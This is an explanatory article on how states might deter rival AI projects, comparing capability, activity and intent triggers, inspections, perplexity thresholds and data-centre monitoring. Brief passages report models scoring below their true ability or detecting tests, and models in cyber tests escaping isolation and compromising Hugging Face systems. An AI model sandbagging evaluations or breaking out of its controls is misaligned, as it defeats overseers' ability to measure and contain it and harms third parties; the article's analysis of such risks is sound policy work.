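# Capability-based, activity-based and intent-based triggers for deterring AI projects

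## How a state would threaten a rival's AI project, and the three kinds of trigger

Deterrence means using threats to keep another state from doing something. Since 2025, researchers on AI and international security have debated whether it could work against AI projects. One state would threaten to sabotage another's project, by cyberattack or by force, if the project came close to giving its owner a lead that nobody else could resist. Any such threat needs a trigger, the fact or event that sets off the response. The trigger could be what the rival's AI models can do, what its laboratories are doing, or what its leaders say or want. A foreign government can learn some of these facts far more easily than others, and a wrong guess could lead it to attack a harmless project or fail to act against a dangerous one.

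### Deterrence and its parts

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, explains the theory of deterrence. To deter an action is to make it less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The state doing this, the deterrer, identifies an act it wants to prevent, sets a red line, and makes a threat, which is a credible commitment to respond if the other state crosses that line. Abecassis uses American policy on Taiwan as an example. The unwanted act is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, the implicit red line is the start of that attack, and the response might include American military intervention and severe economic damage. Washington deliberately keeps its position vague, a policy it calls "strategic ambiguity".

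A red line is a trigger that the deterrer has communicated to its rival, precisely or vaguely. A trigger that appears only in a secret war plan may still lead to an attack, but it does not deter the rival, because the rival does not know about it.

The threatened response can work by denial or by punishment. Denial persuades a state that its act would fail, as when a protector arms an ally to repel an invasion. Punishment threatens a separate harm, such as economic sanctions, severe enough to leave the state worse off even if the act succeeds. MIRI notes that specialists often regard denial as steadier and less escalatory, provided that the deterrer can make the act fail. Wrecking a rival's AI project would be denial, while attacking the rival's ports because it has such a project would be punishment.

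### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied this theory to AI in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to sabotage rivals' bids for AI dominance, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

In Wildeford's summary (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*), the case for deterrence starts from the claim that superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, leads to world domination. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how this could happen. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around other states' nuclear deterrents.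 It would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Promises would not help much, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that Russia would not be reassured by American assurances of peaceful use. A state that sees its survival at stake either way has a strong motive to stop the project early.

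MAIM's name echoes the Cold War doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction, but it relies on sabotage or attack to stop a future threat, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it defeats the proposal.

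Choosing a trigger for stopping an AI project is very different from choosing one for nuclear retaliation. A nuclear strike is a discrete event, so a government that promises to retaliate for one can tell fairly easily whether it has happened. But to stop a dangerous AI project, a government has to recognise the danger while it is still in preparation.

The proposal arranges possible responses on an escalation ladder. MIRI lists the rungs, from lowest to highest, as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, kinetic (physical) attacks, and broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. The last rung moves the threat from denial to punishment. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and suits a deterring state that does not know in advance which measure will be enough.

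Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the forecast that states will deter each other's AI projects into three premises, with China as the deterrer and the United States as the rival for simplicity. The premises are that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that given this expectation it will act forcefully enough to delay American AI development by at least six months, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney's guesses for these are about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25%. Delaney notes that the premises are not fully independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation. He also distinguishes the forecast from the recommendation that often accompanies it, since someone can expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects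 and still think it unwise to encourage them.

### What a red line has to do

Abecassis turned his account of deterrence into a checklist. With "rival" for the state under threat, his seven conditions are:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer is able to carry out its threat.
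5. The rival believes that the deterrer is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern red lines, and MIRI considers them MAIM's main weakness. Part of the problem is that threats and inspections may each depend on the other. MAIM's proponents say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone. But if the state needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed a red line, it cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing until it has them. MIRI's way out would be to threaten things that are easier to see, including harmless AI projects or assets with no link to AI, which is a much harsher kind of coercion.

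Hendrycks and Khoja dispute how much precision condition 3 requires. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example involving Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published what a jet or drone must do before a member state shoots it down, yet Russia would probably intrude more often if it were sure its aircraft would be left alone. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threat to sabotage a project when "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations.

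These examples bear on condition 3 much more than on condition 2. A vague line can frighten a rival who is unsure where it lies, but it doesn't help a deterrer who can't tell how far the rival has gone. The deterrers in these examples can tell, because NATO's radars can detect the jet and the owner of a power grid notices an outage. Mazarr worries that with AI, intelligence on the other side's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

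### Does the threat give the rival a reason to stop?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, raised a different objection in 2025, which belongs under condition 6. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state that gives up its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". The state loses the programme either way, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

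A little algebra shows what the objection depends on. Let G be the rival's gain if it crosses the line and succeeds, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and C any cost of the attack beyond the loss of the programme. Let V be the worth of whatever AI programme the rival may keep if it respects the line. Respecting the line is the better choice when

V > (1 − p)G − pC.

The RAND objection describes the case where V and C are both close to zero, so the rival does better by pressing on unless sabotage is certain to work. If G is 100, V is 30 and C is zero, a chance of successful sabotage above 70% is enough to deter the rival. If V is only 1, the chance has to exceed 99%. A leader who thinks G means permanent dominance may well value the permitted programme that little by comparison.

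The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja works partly by keeping V large. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods of AI research, above all automated research, in which AI systems do the research and development without people in the loop. (MAIM's term for this is "intelligence recursion".) A rival could then keep a valuable programme by choosing safer methods. Even a rival determined to race regardless would have to spend heavily on protecting its laboratories instead of on research, so the threat can slow and redirect a project even if it fails to stop it.

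This answers the objection only if the trigger is narrow enough to leave the rival something worth keeping, and a trigger that covers nearly all advanced AI is not. MIRI would nonetheless set the trigger early, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because a foreign government could monitor those more easily. MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

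The value of p is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge, heat-emitting data centres that cannot easily go underground, lax security at most laboratories and fragile supply chains for chips. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project at best, because developers can return to a version of the model saved before the damage. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the two sides slowed each other's projects without halting them, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

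Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed strategies that do not rely on the threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while both make their AI infrastructure and societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the temptation to sabotage comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. If they are right, even a government that does not want to make such threats needs to know what might trigger a strike by its rival.

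### Capability, activity and intent

What would have to be true for the threatened response to begin? The answer separates the three kinds of trigger.

A capability trigger fires when a rival's AI model can do a certain thing, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Three candidates, from the MAIM list of critical capabilities as MIRI reports it, are highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An activity trigger fires when the rival's laboratories are doing a certain thing, such as training a model above some size, running thousands of AIs as researchers, or taking measures against spies and saboteurs. An intent trigger fires when the rival's leaders have declared a certain aim, or when the deterrer judges that they hold it. A declaration is a public fact, while the deterrer's judgement is about what the leaders privately intend, so the two versions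 can give different results for the same government.

An old formula helps to show what each kind measures. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced a commonplace of defence analysis back to an article of 1958 by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent.

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat disappears if either falls to zero. Singer, who was discussing disarmament, proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat instead ended with the fall of the Soviet Union, which removed the intent even though the weapons remained.

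Capability and intent have no established units, but invented numbers can show how the triggers differ. Suppose one rival has a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.2, and another has 0.45 and 0.4. If threat is measured as capability times intent, both score 0.18 and look equally threatening. Yet a capability trigger set at 0.8 would fire only on the first rival, and an intent trigger set at 0.3 would fire only on the second. A state that uses a capability trigger in effect treats intent as fixed, usually at the worst value it can imagine. A state that uses an intent trigger may threaten a government that boasts of far more than its engineers can build.

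Activity does not appear in the formula, but it is evidence about both factors. A laboratory that runs a large fleet of AI researchers must have models that can do at least some of the work, and somebody must have decided to pay for it. The inference about capability is usually safer than the one about intent, because people do the same thing for different reasons. A company seeking profit may look much like a state seeking dominance.

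Singer's terms need two qualifications when applied to AI. By "capability" he means a state's power to do harm, and a model's ability is only one ingredient of that. Mazarr expects many gains from advanced AI to take years to become tangible advantages, because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce the goods. In Singer's formula, a threat also requires hostile intent, but a government with entirely peaceful aims could still lose control of a superintelligent system. An intent trigger is therefore much less useful to a deterring state that mainly fears loss of control than to one that mainly fears conquest.

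### Four hard cases

A limit on the size of training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, is an activity trigger, because training is something a laboratory does. Governments would care about size mainly because bigger runs tend to yield stronger models, but the limit still differs from a capability trigger, under which a large run is only evidence of a violation. The difference matters if a state attacks because of a large run and the model turns out to be mediocre. If the state had forbidden models above a certain ability, it was wrong about the model's ability. If it had forbidden runs above a certain size, it made no factual mistake, though the rule may have been a poor one. A large run reveals little about intent under either rule, since a company may train a large model simply to sell access to it.

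Suppose a developer keeps a strong model for internal use. A capability trigger still fires as soon as the model has the forbidden ability. An activity trigger fires only if the staff do something forbidden with the model. Non-release alone is not enough to establish intent, because it is equally consistent with worry about misuse, a wish to stay ahead of competitors, or a state's plan for a surprise.

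The favorite example of MAIM's defenders is the fleet of AIs doing research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call "a specific activity worth deterring". A laboratory would first have a model that could do AI research unaided, and would later put many copies of it to work. A trigger based on the activity fires only at the second step, and MIRI objects that this is as late as anyone could possibly react. A trigger based on the capability fires earlier but covers more projects, because a model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI development. The activity is also a matter of degree. Delaney calls self-improvement by AI "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line, which leaves room for salami slicing, the approach to a forbidden outcome in steps too small to justify a response.

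Finally, suppose a government announces a national superintelligence project but has not yet begun it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes what such a project might look like, with the American government racing to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The announcement would meet an intent-based trigger but not one based on capability or activity. The deterrer could warn, punish or prepare, but it could not yet sabotage the project, because no data centre or training run would exist. Once the government ordered chips and hired staff, an activity-based trigger could apply too, and the spending would make the announcement harder to dismiss as talk. Such spending may be what theorists call a costly signal, one that a state with other intentions would find too expensive to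 imitate.

The three kinds of trigger are hardest to tell apart when a state uses one kind of fact as evidence of another. Security hardening, the protection of models, staff and data centres against theft or attack, is an activity. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja would read it as confirmation of belligerent intentions in a rival that has dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends hardening as a way to calm the competition. A deterring state that uses hardening as its trigger has to say whether it objects to the hardening itself or only to the intentions it suggests.

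The type of trigger determines what spies or inspectors have to find. For a capability trigger, they need either the model itself, so that they can test it, or trustworthy results from someone who has. For an activity trigger, they need evidence about buildings, chips, electricity use, computer logs and staff. The MAIM proposal's verification measures include location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which fit activity triggers best. For a trigger based on inferred intent, the useful evidence is in private conversations, internal plans and budgets, so an inspector with full access to every data centre in the country might learn nothing decisive.

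### Three tests for a trigger

Observability is how easily a foreign government can find out, in time to act, whether the trigger's condition holds. It corresponds to condition 2 on Abecassis's list. It depends partly on the rival's own security. The MIRI agenda describes a narrow workable range in which projects are secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but not so secure that foreign states can no longer see their progress and sabotage it. The agenda expresses doubt that a regime of mutual sabotage threats would stay stable without a high degree of visibility, and it describes visibility as hard to predict.

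Resistance to gaming is how hard it would be for a rival to reach the dangerous outcome without setting off the trigger. It is condition 1 with the added assumption that the rival is deliberately trying to get around the trigger. The rival may hide a model's ability, split a project into smaller pieces or rename it. A state may also game a trigger in the opposite direction, by exaggerating its progress to frighten others or win concessions. A trigger that is easy to observe may still be easy to game if the rival can stage what the deterrer observes.

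Risk of mistaken escalation is the chance that a trigger leads to sabotage or war that the true state of the project did not warrant. The usual cause is a false alarm, in which the trigger fires on a harmless project. The opposite error, a miss, leaves a dangerous project alone, and reducing one error often increases the other. The rival can also make a mistake, by interpreting a low rung of the ladder as the start of a general attack. No single item on the checklist covers this danger, although a clearly communicated line reduces it.

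A clear line does worse on the second test, however, because a rival that knows exactly where the line is can work right up to it, while a vague line forces the rival to keep some distance. Hendrycks and Khoja value ambiguity for that reason and rely on continuing talks between governments to keep them from having to guess at each other's limits. Mazarr fears that if the talks fall short, each side will study the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and neither will know which discovery would trigger action.

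## Triggers set on what a rival's models can do

A state that announces a capability trigger tells its rival which AI abilities it would respond to if it discovered them. The main argument for this kind of trigger is that it is based directly on what the state fears. If Chinese leaders fear an American model that can break into the computers controlling their nuclear forces, they have no particular reason to care how large a training run produced it. The developer might have found a better algorithm, stolen another company's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does) or attached new tools to an old model. A capability trigger covers all of these routes, as well as any that nobody has thought of yet.

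*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, proposes basing policy on three "critical capabilities", in cyberattack, virology and AI research, rather than on general labels such as AGI. It argues that AI progress is too uneven for there to be a single moment when AGI arrives. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry", and a later system might automate much of the economy before it learned to fold clothes.

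Hendrycks and colleagues reserve deterrence for superweapons and runaway automated research. They assign terrorism to nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous models away from rogue groups, and they did not intend their list of capabilities as a set of triggers for sabotage. The distinction matters for virology. They reported in 2025 that some leading models, without their bioweapons safeguards, already outperformed experts on numerous virology benchmarks. A government that used expert-level virology as its trigger, and accepted benchmark scores as proof, would already have had grounds to attack when the paper came out.

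### How companies write their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls "critical capability levels". The companies use them to decide what safeguards a model needs, but a government drafting a red line would probably start from the same thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, OpenAI requires such safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. The Critical level covers the case that would worry a foreign government most, a model that is already dangerous while it is still inside the company. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious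 risks. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

For AI research, the most detailed definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. It concerns systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, which is close to what a rival state fears. The fields include energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess. It will treat the threshold as met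 in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with the automation of AI research.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. It measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. Because gains multiply, doubling the rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Two such years of progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

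A foreign government could not apply either definition from outside. To judge whether models could replace a whole research staff, it would have to know what the staff do. The acceleration test requires internal records of progress and an estimate of how much of it AI caused. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects, but an outsider would mostly notice one only after it had begun.

Even Anthropic cannot yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it acknowledges that organisations may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It also revises the policy's wording often, issuing four versions between February and May 2026 and a fifth in July. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A rival would find it hard to respect a red line that changed every few weeks.

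This vagueness is common in the field. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed existing thresholds alongside a workshop of 22 experts and judged them "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". Their example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently. They also regard an ability as only a source of risk, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but those numbers measure harm, and somebody still has to estimate which abilities would lead to it.

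Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more concrete measure, which is to test whether amateurs in a closed setting can build powerful biological or cyber weapons with a model's help. The test could give a fairly clear answer, but the rival would have to supply the model.

A company can tolerate a vague threshold because the people who wrote it also run the tests and decide what to do about the results. A deterrer and its rival have no common judge to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

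### What a foreign government could find out

The easiest way to learn about a rival's model is to use it. Anyone with an account can question a public model, and independent testers publish scores. But public models usually have safeguards that block dangerous requests, so ordinary users can't see everything the model can do. Developers sometimes let a friendly government's testers switch the safeguards off, but they are unlikely to do this for a government that is threatening to attack them.

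Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets a foreign government run a model on its own machines, remove the safeguards, train it further on specialist data and test it for as long as it likes. This gives better evidence of what the model can do than any other channel, but the evidence is of little use to a deterrer because publication is irreversible. Destroying the data centre where the developer trained the model would leave the copies held elsewhere intact.

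Spies can sometimes get information about models that a company has not released. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unpatched flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A spy might obtain internal test results that way, or messages in which engineers describe a new model. MIRI warns that a government reading such messages from a distance also has to interpret the developers' feelings about their work, which adds to the uncertainty. A government could learn much more by stealing the model's weights. But Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder places weight theft above the threshold for covert sabotage, a rung higher than espionage. A government that stole a model to check whether its rival had crossed a red line would therefore already be escalating.

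Inspection would avoid theft, but even invited inspectors can struggle to share and interpret what they find. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation and a high level of access. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to combine it.

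A Chinese government reading the assessment would get an American organisation's verdict without most of the supporting evidence. Sending a Chinese inspector to the premises would make Anthropic's worry much more serious, since details that reveal what a model can do may also help someone build another. To avoid this, Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would analyse code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They call the idea speculative, and code and commands are better evidence of what a laboratory is doing than of what its models can do.

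All these channels work worst for models that are never released. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI announced the preliminary evidence about its cyber ability. If OpenAI had said nothing and kept the model for internal use, a foreign government could have tested every product on the market and still known little about the model it had most reason to fear.

Such an announcement can alert a foreign government to a gap between internal and public models, but it does not show how wide the gap is or what else the internal model can do. A nervous government might well assume the worst. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the same problem, that outsiders cannot see what happens in AI companies. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. That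 could reduce that uncertainty if foreign governments believed the evaluators.

### Sudden and unplanned abilities

A deterrer may get little warning before a model crosses the threshold. Some of the more realistic tests of cyberattack ability use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Jackson and colleagues welcome the ranges of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as a move towards real-world conditions.

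Success on such a test can come suddenly, because a break-in is a chain of steps and one failed step can end it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 30 steps and a model has the same independent probability *p* of completing each one. Its chance of completing the attack is *p*³⁰, which is about 0.1% when *p* is 0.8, 4% when *p* is 0.9, and 74% when *p* is 0.99. Steady improvement on the individual steps would therefore produce mostly failed attacks for a long time, then a rapid rise in success. A deterrer with access to the results for each step would see the danger coming, but the developer and the testers hold those records.

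The early warning may therefore have to come from the developer, as it did with Astra. But a developer that expected to be sabotaged for giving a warning would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Even developers may get little warning that a model will have a dangerous ability. MIRI points out that they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at one narrow task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also produce a dangerous ability without aiming for it, because advanced models tend to improve at many tasks together. Deterrence works by giving the rival a reason to hold back, but a rival that cannot tell in advance which training run will set off the trigger can avoid it only by stopping well short. That may mean giving up much of the harmless progress that a narrow capability trigger was supposed to permit.

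A model's abilities can also grow after training. Developers refine the finished model and add "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. MIRI notes that developers cannot entirely foresee the results. A model that passed an inspection in March might therefore cross the line in June without any new large training run. Hendrycks and colleagues call this problem "capability overhang" when a model's weights have been published, because later improvements can take the model well beyond what the original safety tests found. The deterrer would have to keep testing or set its line low enough to leave room for growth.

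### Ways around the trigger

The simplest way for a rival to evade a capability trigger is to release nothing and publish no results. The rival gives up sales, but a government paying for the project may not mind.

A rival that does allow testing can influence which tests people run and which results they see. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried about developers gaming benchmarks and under-reporting results. They also noted the lack of standard templates for comparing scores between companies. Models may score below their true ability, either because a developer has arranged it or because the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

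The trade-off between clear and vague lines also applies to the choice of tests. A rival that knows the exact tests can prepare its models for them. If the deterrer doesn't specify the tests, as Anthropic doesn't for its own thresholds, the two sides can argue afterwards about what should have counted.

If a trigger applies only to the model, a rival could also evade it by submitting the bare model for inspection and keeping the software around it elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, because a model alone may be much less capable than the same model with the right software.

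Developers have some reason to want low scores even without a foreign threat, since crossing a threshold costs money. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The threat of sabotage would make the penalty for scoring well much larger.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

One response to the trouble with individual tests is to look for a single number that tracks ability in general. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a number in November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure, perplexity, indicates how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a text of *N* words and, before seeing each word, gives the word that actually comes next a probability *pᵢ*. Then

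loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one half, its perplexity would fall to 2, so lower is better. Real models predict fragments of words, but perplexity works the same way. Loss and perplexity rise and fall together, so people in this debate use the two terms almost interchangeably.

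OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Pachocki published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests and has not set an exact threshold, according to the news analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

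Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it should reflect gains from more efficient methods, which let a laboratory build a stronger model with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development.

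Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his figures, including scores on a capability index on which higher is better:

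| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. If the laboratories had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it with an index of 137, while o3, at 149, would have stayed within it. If the index is a fair guide to danger, a deterrer using this limit as its trigger would have raised a false alarm over GPT-4.5 and missed o3.

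Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Both objections are stronger between hostile states, because companies that sincerely want to slow down together may refrain from exploiting loopholes, but a government racing for dominance would look for them.

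A foreign government would also struggle to obtain usable figures. Each company measures loss with its own code, and oaoage reports that outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. A single threshold for every laboratory would require a common measurement. The published curves have some value as supporting evidence, since a sudden steepening would justify questions, but they come from the companies under observation.

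Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He might decide otherwise if the readers included foreign officers choosing when to sabotage OpenAI's data centres.

### Peaceful uses and late alarms

A capability trigger can lead to a mistaken attack even when the deterrer has measured the ability correctly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the abilities that help defenders find and fix security flaws can also help attackers steal passwords and exploit those flaws. A company using its model to repair hospital software would therefore set off a trigger based on cyber ability. The rival could truthfully say its purposes were peaceful, but the deterrer would have little reason to believe it, since Hendrycks and colleagues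 observe that militaries want these same hazardous abilities.

Accidents could make the confusion worse. During internal tests of cyber ability in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. If the systems had belonged to a foreign defence ministry, that government would have discovered a dangerous ability through what looked like an attack.

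Capability triggers also tend to fire late, because the ability has to exist before anyone can detect it. MIRI borrows the term "breakout" from nuclear policy, where it means the distance between permitted work and a weapon. That distance could be extremely short for AI, since a model that writes software unaided might soon produce a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. The deterrer would then attack when its rival had a powerful new means of defending its networks or hitting back.

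Uncertain test results would make the timing harder still. Suppose a government had announced that it would sabotage any project that reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. In August 2026, when OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that level, the government would have had to choose between sabotaging a project whose model might fall short and waiting for confirmation while the work continued.

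Setting the line lower would give the deterrer more time but cause more false alarms. The three Claude Sonnet models in Kaplan's comparison rose from 130 to 140 on the capability index with almost no change in loss, so a government relying on loss for warning would have noticed very little. To be sure of stopping the series before 140, the government might have had to act at 130, against a model it did not consider dangerous.

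## Triggers set on training runs and automated research

An activity trigger can fire earlier than a capability trigger, because a laboratory must train a model before the model can do anything dangerous. Training also takes chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. A deterrer that watches for these things might be able to act before the rival starts training a dangerous model.

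*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) surveys ways to catch states that break AI treaties. It describes a good warning as early, meaning that it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that other states are very likely to notice the violation. A state trying to deter AI projects needs warnings that are early and reliable even where no treaty exists. It can learn of a new data centre fairly easily, but it will struggle to find out what the chips inside are being used for.

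### What a data centre reveals

The three largest AI data centres can each draw more electricity than San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a government that watches construction could have many months of warning.

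Public evidence is enough for these estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers find sites through company announcements, the news and social media, then study satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is especially informative because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the coolers outside a building give a rough idea of how much power the computers inside can use. A government could also use infrared images. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run and need cooling around the clock.

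Public coverage is incomplete, however. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, although it looked for the biggest sites first and doubts it has missed many larger ones. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as one method among several, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough by themselves.

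### Training or serving customers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, and that analysts may even mistake another industrial building for a data centre. Confirming that a site is for AI doesn't establish what it is used for. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers sites that experiment on models, train them or run finished models for users. The operator can switch the same chips between these uses without changing anything that a satellite can see.

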